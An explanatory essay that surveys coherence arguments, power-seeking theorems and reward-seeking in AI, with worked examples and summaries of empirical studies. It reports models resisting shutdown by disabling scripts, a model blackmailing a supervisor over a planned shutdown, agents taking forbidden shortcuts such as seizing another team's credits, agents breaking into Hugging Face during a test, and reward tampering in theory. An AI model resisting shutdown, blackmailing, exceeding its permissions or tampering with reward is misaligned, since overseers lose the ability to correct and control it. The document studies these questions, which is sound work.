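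The proof measures utility with gambles. The best outcome has a utility of 1 and the worst has a utility of 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability $p$ at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a chance $p$ of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. Suppose someone ranks a week in Rome above a week in Paris, and Paris above staying home. If they are indifferent between Paris and a 70% chance of Rome (otherwise staying home), Paris has a utility of 0.7. An even chance of Paris or home is then worth 0.35, so we can predict, without asking, that they would give it up for a 40% chance of Rome.

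### Three pennies

The theorem doesn't explain why an agent would satisfy the axioms. The usual defense of them is the money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that it currently has A. It pays a penny to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It has A again but is three pennies poorer, and it loses three more each time the cycle repeats.

Gustafsson (2022) uses arguments of this kind to defend each of the axioms as a requirement of rationality. Writers on AI, beginning with Steve Omohundro in 2007, turned the idea into a forecast:

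1. An agent that can't be described as maximizing expected utility will sometimes follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off in some way it cares about and better off in none.
2. Sufficiently capable agents will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will act as expected utility maximizers.

Many of these writers then inferred that such agents would seek power, a claim that has its own theorems. Step 1 was supposed to be pure mathematics. Step 2 is a bridging assumption, because something in training would have to remove the exploitable habits.

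### Thornley and Yudkowsky

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that no theorem establishes step 1. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem does not involve dominated strategies. The Dutch book theorems concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain only an agent's probabilities, not its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it links undominated policies to maximizing expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

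An agent can have incomplete preferences even though it always has to choose something. In Thornley's example, someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. Many people would still have no preference, and Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

A trader could try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar, swaps both for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, losing a dollar. Its preferences allow the second swap but don't require it. Thornley's agent also follows a rule never to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down, so after giving up the egg and the dollar, it refuses the egg alone. If its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the coming offers, it can always follow this rule without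 acting against a preference.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who had long used coherence arguments, replied by trying to supply the missing theorem. He argued that money pumps rule out intransitive preferences. If an agent has no preference between two goods, a trader can swap one for the other in whichever direction completes a cycle, and the agent has no reason to object. He concluded that the agent's preferences must also be complete, and that the complete class theorem then shows it must maximize expected utility.

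Thornley answered that the money pump rules out only cyclic preferences, not all intransitive ones. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C has intransitive preferences without a cycle. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz also describes money pumps as arguments for "the acyclicity requirement on preferences".

Other participants in the debate argued that the loophole is narrower. If the agent is truly indifferent between A and C, a trader can charge it a dollar to go from C to B and another to go from B to A, then pay it one dollar to return to C. The agent ends up a dollar poorer, and Thornley conceded this case. If the agent instead has a preference gap between A and C, it might pick C over A and then pay two pennies to get back to A. Thornley replied that an agent with foresight would anticipate this and pick A at the start.

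Yudkowsky also compared Thornley's argument to pointing at a rock, which the theorem doesn't apply to because a rock has no preferences. Thornley replied that a rock counts as indifferent between all options, so its preferences are complete. By that standard a rock is an expected utility maximizer, so we shouldn't infer much about an AI system from that label alone. Isaiah Andrews, an economist at MIT, makes the related point in *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) that coherent behavior can serve any objective, including a terrible one.

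Thornley is right about the mathematics. He also conceded that anyone who builds the most powerful agent they can may well end up with something close to a utility maximizer. Finding out whether this happens requires experiments.

### Fitting a utility function to a language model

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported the first large experiment of this kind. The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 language models which of two states they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each one.

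They then gave every outcome $x$ a bell-shaped range of utilities with mean $m_x$ and variance $v_x$, and chose the numbers that best fitted the answers. To compare $x$ with $y$, they divided the gap between the means by the combined spread:

$$d = \frac{m_x - m_y}{\sqrt{v_x + v_y}}$$

The predicted probability of choosing $x$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $d$. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, then $d = 1$ and the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

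Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples of outcomes formed cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of triples. As models grew, the utility they assigned to a lottery also came closer to the probability-weighted average utility of its outcomes. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

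This is the best evidence for the coherence forecast, which was made many years earlier and correctly predicted the direction of the change. The explanation behind the forecast is more doubtful, because nobody exploited these models' inconsistent preferences to take money from them during training. Perhaps better models of human writing give more consistent answers about what is good because people mostly agree on which outcomes are better.

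The experiment also could not test completeness in Thornley's sense. Mazeika and colleagues took decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but a model that may answer only "A" or "B" cannot express a preferential gap. Testing for a gap would require adding a dollar to one option and seeing whether the choice changes.

Smaller studies suggest that the kind of training matters as well as model size. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested ten Llama models on choices between gambles and found them mostly transitive. The exceptions were all chat or instruct versions, which developers had trained further to follow instructions. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested all four axioms and found that models complied more when they could reason in writing before answering, and often failed without it.

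### Seven-step ladders

A utility function that fits one set of answers might not fit the next. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by making Mazeika's outcomes gradually better or worse. Each of their 100 "ladders" has an original outcome at step 4, with three worse versions below it and three better ones above. A ladder might run from a severe recession to a very mild one. One AI model wrote the ladders, and another checked that each step was an improvement.

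The researchers compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the seven steps of one ladder beat one statement. Making an outcome better should never make the model choose it less often, so a curve passes only if

$$p_1 \leq p_2 \leq \cdots \leq p_7$$

Win rates of 0.10, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65, 0.75 and 0.90 pass. If the fifth number were 0.45, the curve would fail.

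| Model | Pairs of steps ranked correctly (reasoning off → on) | Curves that pass (off → on) | Curves with a significant upward trend (off → on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 95.8% → 98.5% | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 98.4% → 99.2% | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.0% → 99.4% | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |

When the models compared two steps of a ladder directly, they nearly always chose the better one. They were much less consistent when they compared the same steps with something else. Reasoning raised the pass rate at every model size, but the largest model did worse than Mini both with and without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent models are and that coherence does not emerge with scale.

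The test is strict in that a single changed answer out of 20 can make a whole curve fail. If dips occurred independently, a pass rate of 58.6% would mean that about 91% of individual steps had no dip. Even the formula Mazeika and colleagues used allows small dips when a better outcome has a more variable utility.

The test is also too lenient in one respect, because a flat curve passes. A ladder that loses to the same statement at all seven steps scores seven zeros, which counts as a perfect result. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, 80.1% with reasoning, but its curves were also unusually flat, and only 58% of them had a significant upward trend. Reasoning made upward trends rarer in all three GPT-5.4 models, so part of the improvement from reasoning may come from flatter curves.

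The result on scale also contradicts Mazeika and colleagues less than it seems to. They compared models across a very wide range of ability, while the main evidence against their finding comes from three models in one family, and the smaller ones may have learned from larger ones. Cycles may become rare as models improve, while finer inconsistencies remain.

### Prompts, bets and fear

Beliefs have to be consistent too. Bruno de Finetti proved that someone who bets at their stated probabilities can be sold a set of bets that is certain to lose money, called a Dutch book, exactly when no probability distribution fits those probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that a stock will rise and a 50% chance that it won't. A trader sells it two tickets, one for 60 cents that pays $1 if the stock rises and one for 50 cents that pays $1 if it doesn't. The trader collects $1.10, pays out $1,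 and keeps 10 cents whatever happens.

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models to forecast related events in stock returns and calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee from those forecasts. They found substantial incoherence, and adding irrelevant details to the question could increase it tenfold. Andrews also cites Chadwick and colleagues (2025), who used money pumps to exploit models' stated preferences.

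Irrelevant details can also affect models' preferences. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models trade risk against return much like the rational investors in textbooks, but distinguished this from the ability to ignore features of a question that have no economic meaning. Tak and colleagues found that a small reasoning model normally chose whichever gamble had the higher expected value, but never gambled after a prompt meant to induce mild fear. A utility function fitted under one prompt may therefore not describe the same model under another.

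### Do larger models make more systematic mistakes?

If a capable system consistently pursued the wrong goal, its mistakes should all point in the same direction. In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the opposite, that more intelligent systems become more of a "hot mess", with behavior that no single goal explains. He and colleagues tested the idea in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) by asking the same questions many times and splitting the errors in two:

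$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

The paper measures incoherence as the share of a model's total error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a squared error of 4, all from bias. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half has the same average squared error, all from variance.

On science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, the models' errors were more scattered when the models reasoned for longer, even across repeated attempts at the same question. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the scatter in most cases, which fits the gains on the ladders. An unusually long chain of reasoning may mostly be a sign that the model is struggling.

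In one family of models, errors on easy questions became more systematic as the models grew, while errors on the hardest questions became less systematic, though Hägele and colleagues describe the second trend as noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that steps toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which means they learned to head for the lowest point sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

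RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objects that the paper does not use "incoherence" in its ordinary sense, and that the experiments do not support the paper's claims about future alignment. A second blog post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, argues that something unrelated to the models could also explain the results.

The objection to the definition seems arithmetically right to me. If squared bias falls from 9 to 1 and variance from 3 to 1, the model has improved on both, but its "incoherence" has doubled from 25% to 50%. Hägele and colleagues also acknowledge that bias could dominate if developers trained a model on the wrong objective, which they believe was not a significant factor in their tasks. The study is decent evidence against expecting size alone to make behavior consistent, but it doesn't show how a model with a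 bad goal would fail.

### Offering models what they prefer

The coherence forecast was about how systems act, and a ranking of outcomes matters most if a system works to bring about the ones it ranks highly. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted utilities for seven models over outcomes such as saving people of various nationalities or adopting various policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting.

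The same models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated Chinese texts. The prompt described a competition in which a sponsor promised to fund an outcome if the model's entry won. One version of the prompt used an outcome the model had ranked high, and the other used one it had ranked low. AI judges compared the two pieces of work without seeing the promise.

| Comparison | How often the first version won |
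|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Direct request for effort or no request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives worked no better than offering nothing, and letting the models reason before writing didn't help. The models could have written better essays, because simply asking for effort improved their work, and the judges could detect the improvement. The result for harmful outcomes also suggests that the models did not simply ignore the promised consequences.

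A utility maximizer with effort to spare would have worked harder for the outcomes it preferred. The models could still be utility maximizers if they did not believe in the sponsor or did not expect extra effort to change who won. A test with real consequences would be more convincing. Zhou and Ackerman also did not test the most advanced models of the time.

The fitted utilities are still useful despite their null result. In a 2026 study they cite by Slama and colleagues, preferences predicted which charities the models recommended and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A fitted utility function probably predicts a model's choices between outcomes well in settings close to the one in which researchers measured it. It is a poor guide to how hard the model will work for an outcome, and it can't establish that the model has a goal it would pursue unprompted.

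## Do AI agents seek power as the theorems on instrumental goals suggest?

In 2008 Steve Omohundro argued that we can predict some of what an AI system will do without knowing its goals. Whether its goal is to make paperclips or to make people smile, a system will do better if it keeps running, gains computing power and prevents anyone from rewriting that goal.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form, the instrumental convergence thesis, in 2012. The thesis is that certain means, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that this contains two claims. The first is that these means are useful, which is hard to deny, since a robot can't fetch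 coffee after someone switches it off. The second is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them, which doesn't follow. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

Several researchers have tried to put the thesis on a firmer footing with theorems. Most of these build on one from 2021.

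### One way to stop and three ways to continue

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) models an agent that moves between a finite number of states and can always see which one it is in. Each state has a reward. The agent follows an optimal policy, which maximizes total reward after each reward is multiplied by $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. When $\gamma$ is close to 1, rewards in the distant future count almost as much as immediate ones.

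The power of a state $s$ is how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions $R$:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect starting from $s$. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

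Suppose a robot can switch itself off permanently or continue. If it continues, it can choose one of three other end states and stay there. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. The off state has a power of ½, the average of one random number. Continuing leads to a power of ¾, the average of the highest of three random numbers.

If the robot maximizes only its long-run average reward, it will go to whichever of the four end states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the best, so switching off is optimal for a quarter of randomly drawn reward functions and continuing is optimal for the other three quarters.

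The theorem also holds when rewards aren't drawn evenly between 0 and 1. If off has a reward of 10 and the other three end states have 5, 2 and 0, there are 24 ways to arrange those numbers among the four states. Off gets the 10 in six of them, and another end state gets it in the other 18. Turner and colleagues count a claim as true of "most" reward functions if, for every starting list of rewards, at least as many rearrangements favor it as favor its opposite. This doesn't measure the probability that training will produce a particular goal, and they acknowledge in a footnote that some rearrangements may be likelier than others.

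Pac-Man illustrates the result. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends in a single "game over" state, while a player who survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes. For most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score, the optimal policy therefore avoids the ghost. The link between power and optimality doesn't hold by definition, since in another small environment the action that leads to more power (¾ compared with ⅔) is optimal for only a third of random rewards. For the rest, it is a detour.

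Turner and colleagues concluded that agents maximizing average reward would "generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible." They also conjectured that such agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. But they cautioned that trained policies are rarely optimal, that real agents often can't see the whole state of their environment, and that designers usually try to choose good rewards.

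### Ghosts, cherries and apples

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It instead considers whether a decision rule is retargetable, meaning that changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

Suppose Pac-Man can end up with the ghost, a cherry or an apple, and the rule picks the outcome with the highest utility. If the utilities are 10, 5 and 0, it picks the ghost. Swapping the ghost's utility with the cherry's makes it pick the cherry, and swapping the ghost's with the apple's makes it pick the apple. Every setting that leads to death therefore corresponds to two that lead to survival. In general, if every setting that produces one kind of outcome corresponds to $n$ different settings that produce another, at least $n$ times as many settings produce the second kind.

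The rule doesn't have to be sensible for the theorem to apply. One example rule has six settings and chooses death only on the first. The theorem doesn't cover a rule that chooses death on every setting, because changing the setting never changes its choice.

This led Turner and Tadepalli to predict that reinforcement learning, at an advanced stage, would train power-seeking policies for most settings of the reward function, because they expected it to become more retargetable as it improved. The learning algorithm with which DeepMind had mastered many other Atari games never learned to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. Changing the reward could not get it to go anywhere else, so it was not retargetable in the relevant sense. An algorithm that explores better could learn to fetch a key in the first room or a sword beyond it, depending on which earned more reward. Their reasoning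 also explained why the weaker systems of 2022 weren't dangerous.

The prediction relies on the bridging assumption that training attaches value to final outcomes rather than to individual actions. The player in *Montezuma's Revenge* starts with five possible moves. Suppose that every move except climbing down the ladder is fatal. If changing the settings only changed which move the agent liked best, the agent would die under most settings. A language model that has learned to obey certain instructions regardless of the consequences may be closer to this case than to the Pac-Man one.

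Turner came to think that the 2021 result had misled people. In May 2023 he added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post explaining the result. He called the post beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims and "practically irrelevant to alignment." He thought it gave an unrealistic picture of reward by treating it as the agent's goal rather than as a tool for training the agent. He thought the 2022 paper treated reward more realistically.

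### Dreamland

Thorstad makes three objections to the 2021 argument. The first is that the theorem concerns agents avoiding shutdown, but showing that AI threatens humanity requires showing that agents will seek enough power to disempower people. In the theorem, power only means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wants to save the whales could seek that too. This is a good objection to the conjecture about resources, but not to the prediction about shutdown.

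His second objection reverses the count by replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. In the robot example, nine dream states would bring the total to 12 end states, and the best one would be in Dreamland for three quarters of random reward functions. By the theorem's reasoning, most agents would then choose to enter Dreamland.

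If this is right, people can solve the shutdown problem by telling AI systems about Dreamland. If it is wrong, that is presumably because a sensible agent would see that the dream states are all much alike and value them similarly. In that case, the number of states was never a good guide to what agents would do. The answer depends on how finely the modeler divides up the world. The Legg-Hutter measure had a similar weakness, since its rankings depended on a choice of reference machine that the theory couldn't settle.

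Thorstad's third objection is that counting rearranged values reveals little about any actual agent. Suppose he meets an old lady who needs help crossing the street, and he values helping, robbing, blackmailing and murdering her at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Three quarters of the ways to rearrange these numbers give a crime the highest value, the same proportion that favored continuing in the robot example. That doesn't mean he was lucky to end up preferring to help, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make him more likely to commit one.

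This is the most damaging of the three, because the theorem can't predict behavior without some account of which values training produces. But Thorstad also has to make an assumption, that training makes the dangerous rearrangements unlikely. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o told him it would not infect everyone with tumors to speed up cancer research. A model's description of what it would do is weak evidence of how it will behave during a task.

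### What can we predict about an agent with unknown goals?

Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) responds to Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of this critique. Tarsney imagines an expected utility maximizer with randomly generated goals and compares the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about from different positions.

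If one position offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely to choose it. The extra lotteries can't make the agent worse off, and for some goals one of them will be the best available. If the extra lotteries extend the agent's options in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose that position, and will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

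Survival is roughly a case of this. An agent that keeps running can usually do nothing and get the same result as one that has shut down, but it also has other options. The argument compares sets of options without counting states, so it avoids the Dreamland problem.

Tarsney concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains "at least an element of truth" but may not predict much. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. For example, an agent that spends its money on computers can no longer spend it on anything else. He proves that no convergent instrumental goal can rank every pair of options, so the thesis predicts nothing about many choices. It becomes more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, but no one can test such agents.

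He also assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility. It is doubtful that language models do this, and he is skeptical of the usual argument that training will produce agents that do.

### Math problems and a shutdown script

In 2025 Anthropic gave its model Claude 4 fictional emails showing that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. We can't tell from one case whether a drive to survive or something else caused the threat.

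Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, ran a more systematic experiment at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization. Models solved a list of math problems and ran a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a warning that running the command again would start a script to shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it answered later problems anyway, for example by disabling the script.

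*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes the results for thirteen models. With no instruction about shutdown, the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction in the user's prompt to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when the instruction was said to apply even if the task was unfinished, and to 2% only when it was said to take priority over "literally any other instruction".

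The wording and setup greatly affected the results. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) later reported in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* that some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda had already examined the setup in July 2025, in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*. They read the reasoning of one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they made clear that allowing shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. Thorstad adds that resistance also disappeared in three leading models after the researchers told them they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system. Models trying to survive should have resisted more.

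Palisade's researchers also think a drive to complete tasks explains resistance to shutdown better than a will to survive does, ScienceAlert reported. But they found that resistance varied with how strongly a prompt evoked self-preservation, so a survival motive may play some part. However, a model trained on many human stories might respond to such language without having the motive.

A drive to finish the task is still compatible with instrumental convergence, because the models had to stay on to answer the remaining questions. But predicting this doesn't require a theorem about most goals. The models had one goal, which they couldn't achieve while shut down, and unclear instructions about what to do when that goal conflicted with shutdown. A real test would have to change whether the forbidden action was useful and keep everything else the same.

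### Useful and useless shortcuts

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) came close to doing this. It gave ten models seven office-like computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud budget was about to run out. The official procedure was to scale back the team's services or request an extension, and the shortcut was to take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. Other shortcuts included disabling shutdown controls and using an account with higher privileges.

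Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, for 1,680 runs in all. The models took the shortcut in 86 of them, or 5.1%. The counts below are calculated from the total and the differences that the paper reports.

| Version | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| Baseline: shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| Same, but with monitoring | 6 |
| Same, but with a vague policy | 14 |
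| Same, but with critical stakes | 4 |
| Critical stakes and an existential framing | 3 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The two versions with a permitted shortcut are the most direct test of the thesis, because they differed only in whether the shortcut was useful. Models took it 17 times when it helped and once when it didn't, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Usefulness should have mattered much less if the models had been acting out stories about rebellious machines or had misunderstood the rules.

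Blocking the official route raised the rate even more, by 15.7 points over the baseline. The models had tried the official route first in 74 of the 83 clear cases reviewed from all versions. GLM-5.1 took 500 credits from another team and said that finance would reconcile the transfer later. GPT-5.5 faced the same blocked route, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues note that they observed behavior, not goals, and found no direct evidence that the models were planning strategically against their users. Three of the seven tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases, so most of the evidence comes from a few situations repeated over many runs. The comparison also shows only that the models used what helped with their task. Almost any theory that assumes models try to finish their tasks would predict this, including theories unrelated to power.

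### What the theorems leave unexplained

The theorems predict the direction of the simplest result, which is that capable models given an ordinary task and no instructions about shutdown often avoid being shut down. Turner and colleagues published their version four years before Palisade's experiment, and Omohundro's informal argument is much older. Both count as advance predictions, although neither predicts how often any real system will avoid shutdown.

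Turner and Tadepalli's forecast that better training would produce more power-seeking has mixed support. The three most capable models in Palisade's experiment resisted the most. But GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both strong models, never took a shortcut in the 2026 benchmark, where two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. Differences in training might well explain why companies' models vary so much, which the theorems give no reason to expect.

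The models' obedience also needs an explanation other than the theorem. Even when the official route was blocked, they did not take the shortcut in 173 of 210 runs. An agent that cared only about finishing the task would have taken it nearly every time. We could say that these models place a high value on following rules, but every policy is optimal for some reward function, so the theorem is equally compatible with the opposite result. Because the theorem is about most possible reward functions, almost nothing a particular model does could contradict it.

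According to Fortune (2026), University of California researchers found that some models also act to prevent the shutdown of other AI systems. The researchers suggested that the models may have learned this from human examples of protecting loved ones and strangers. In the theorems, an agent gains power by keeping its own options open, so another model's survival would matter only if it increased those options.

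In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents seemed to be seeking information about the test's scoring more than the answers.

Information is a standard example of a convergent instrumental goal. Tarsney argues that free information never reduces the set of lotteries available to an agent, because the agent can always ignore it. This explains why agents that wanted a high score would benefit from knowing the scoring method, but not why they would want a high score. A commenter on Palisade's blog post *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* suggested that reasoning models behave as if they were still in training and a hidden grader would mark their work.

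## Does training on reward produce systems that pursue reward?

If the agents that broke into Hugging Face wanted a high score, reinforcement learning is an obvious possible explanation. Training strengthens whatever earns reward, so enough training might produce a system that pursues reward for its own sake. The mathematical argument for this starts from the convergence theorems of reinforcement learning.

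### Trying everything forever

Value iteration is an algorithm for someone who already knows the rewards and the effects of every action. It keeps a table with an estimate $V(s)$ of the most reward an agent can collect from each state $s$. One sweep through the table replaces every estimate with

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V_k(s') \Big]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that the action leads to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks later rewards.

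Suppose no estimate in the table is off by more than $e$. The sum is an average of those estimates, so it is also off by at most $e$, and multiplying by $\gamma$ reduces that to $\gamma e$. Picking the largest of several numbers, each off by at most $\gamma e$, can't make the error bigger. Every sweep therefore multiplies the worst possible error by $\gamma$. That error falls below 1% of its starting size after 44 sweeps when $\gamma = 0.9$, and after 459 sweeps when $\gamma = 0.99$.

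Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, doesn't need to know the environment in advance. Its table has an entry $Q(s,a)$ for every action in every state. After taking action $a$ in state $s$, receiving reward $r$ and arriving in $s'$, the agent moves the entry a little toward what it has just experienced:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha \Big[ r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \Big]$$

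In 1992 Watkins and Peter Dayan published a full proof that the table converges to the true values, so an agent that chooses the highest entry ends up with an optimal policy. The proof requires the step size $\alpha$ to shrink at a suitable rate and the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often.

An example with two levers shows why the second condition matters. The left lever gives a reward of 1, the right lever gives 10, and both entries start at 0. If the agent pulls the left lever first and then always picks the lever with the higher entry, it will pull the left lever forever and never learn that the right one gives 10.

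No real agent can try every move in every position of a game like chess even once, let alone infinitely often. Large systems also replace the table of estimates with a neural network, where correcting one estimate changes others. In 1995 Leemon Baird built small examples in which such changes make the estimates grow without limit. DeepMind's Atari player succeeded using Q-learning with a neural network, though no theorem covered that combination.

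### A piece of paper in front of the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne, describes what a very capable reward-maximizer would do. Its example is a magic box that displays how well the world is going as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward.

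Everything the agent has seen is consistent with reward depending on either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. The agent can find out which is right by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. When the reward goes up, it learns that reward depends on what the camera sees, and its best plan from then on is to control the camera permanently and stop anyone from interfering. AIXI, the ideal reward-maximizer, would reason in much the same way.

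The argument needs several assumptions about the agent, such as that it has no strong built-in preference for the first hypothesis and that it would lose little reward by running the experiment. The biggest assumption is that the agent plans to maximize its future reward at all. If training satisfied the conditions of the Q-learning theorem, this assumption would be fairly safe, at least as a description of behavior, because an agent with an optimal policy gets as much reward as possible, including any it can get by tampering.

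### Turner's pizza

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued that training on reward does not produce systems that pursue reward. His main example against the convergence theorems is a drug that would be extremely rewarding but is on the other side of the world. Value iteration would pass the drug's high value back from state to state until it reached your current state, and you would set off to get it. People don't do this, because they have never tried the drug and have no reason to try it. Real agents won't try every action, since doing so would soon destroy them, so Turner concluded that the theorems don't apply to them "even a little—even in spirit."

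His own account begins with the claim that a reward strengthens the computations in a network that led to it. Similarly, someone who enjoys a slice of pizza with friends becomes more likely to repeat the thoughts that led there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby", which were about pizza and friends. Rewarding a robot for putting trash in a bin strengthens whatever it was computing at the time, which was probably about trash. The reward can't strengthen computations about reward if the robot never performed any.

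Turner argued that even if training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, those agents need not seek reward. Evolution selected for having descendants, he noted, yet people mostly don't have that as their aim. Suppose an agent can earn reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Training then selects equally strongly for seeking reward, seeking the goal and seeking red things.

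I think Turner was right that the convergence theorems don't support the forecast. The forecast could still be true, just as deep networks were trainable even without a theorem showing they would be. His own account was narrower than its title suggests. He later limited it to policy-gradient methods, the kind now common for language models, in which a grader scores the model's answers and the update makes high-scoring ones more likely. He also listed two situations that might change his conclusion. One is training on a broad range of tasks, which could reinforce thinking about reward because such thinking would help on all of them. The other is starting from a pretrained model, which he had not analyzed.

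Both apply to today's language models. A model trained on internet text learns what graders are before it receives any reward. In a note added in 2025, Turner conceded that he hadn't understood this in 2022, and that reinforcement learning might well strengthen thoughts about graders. He now regards the question as empirical. A trait that is already common when reinforcement learning begins has more chances to earn reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* explores how such "rich-get-richer" dynamics depend on the starting model.

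### Breaking a promise to a supervisor

A model that does what its developers want and one that does what its grader rewards behave identically when the developers and the grader favor the same behavior. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished them by changing what the models believed. They trained two copies of the same model on invented documents written in the style of pretraining data. The first copy's documents implied that the grader rewards a certain behavior while users or developers want the opposite. The second copy's documents swapped these preferences. They measured reward-seeking by how much more the first copy favored the behavior than the second did.

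Stating the preference in a prompt works badly because a capable model may take it for a test. When a prompt spelled out a conflict between grader and user, GPT-5.5 concluded that it was being tested and followed the user.

The main experiments used intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, a model could finish a coding job only by breaking a promise it had made to its supervisor.

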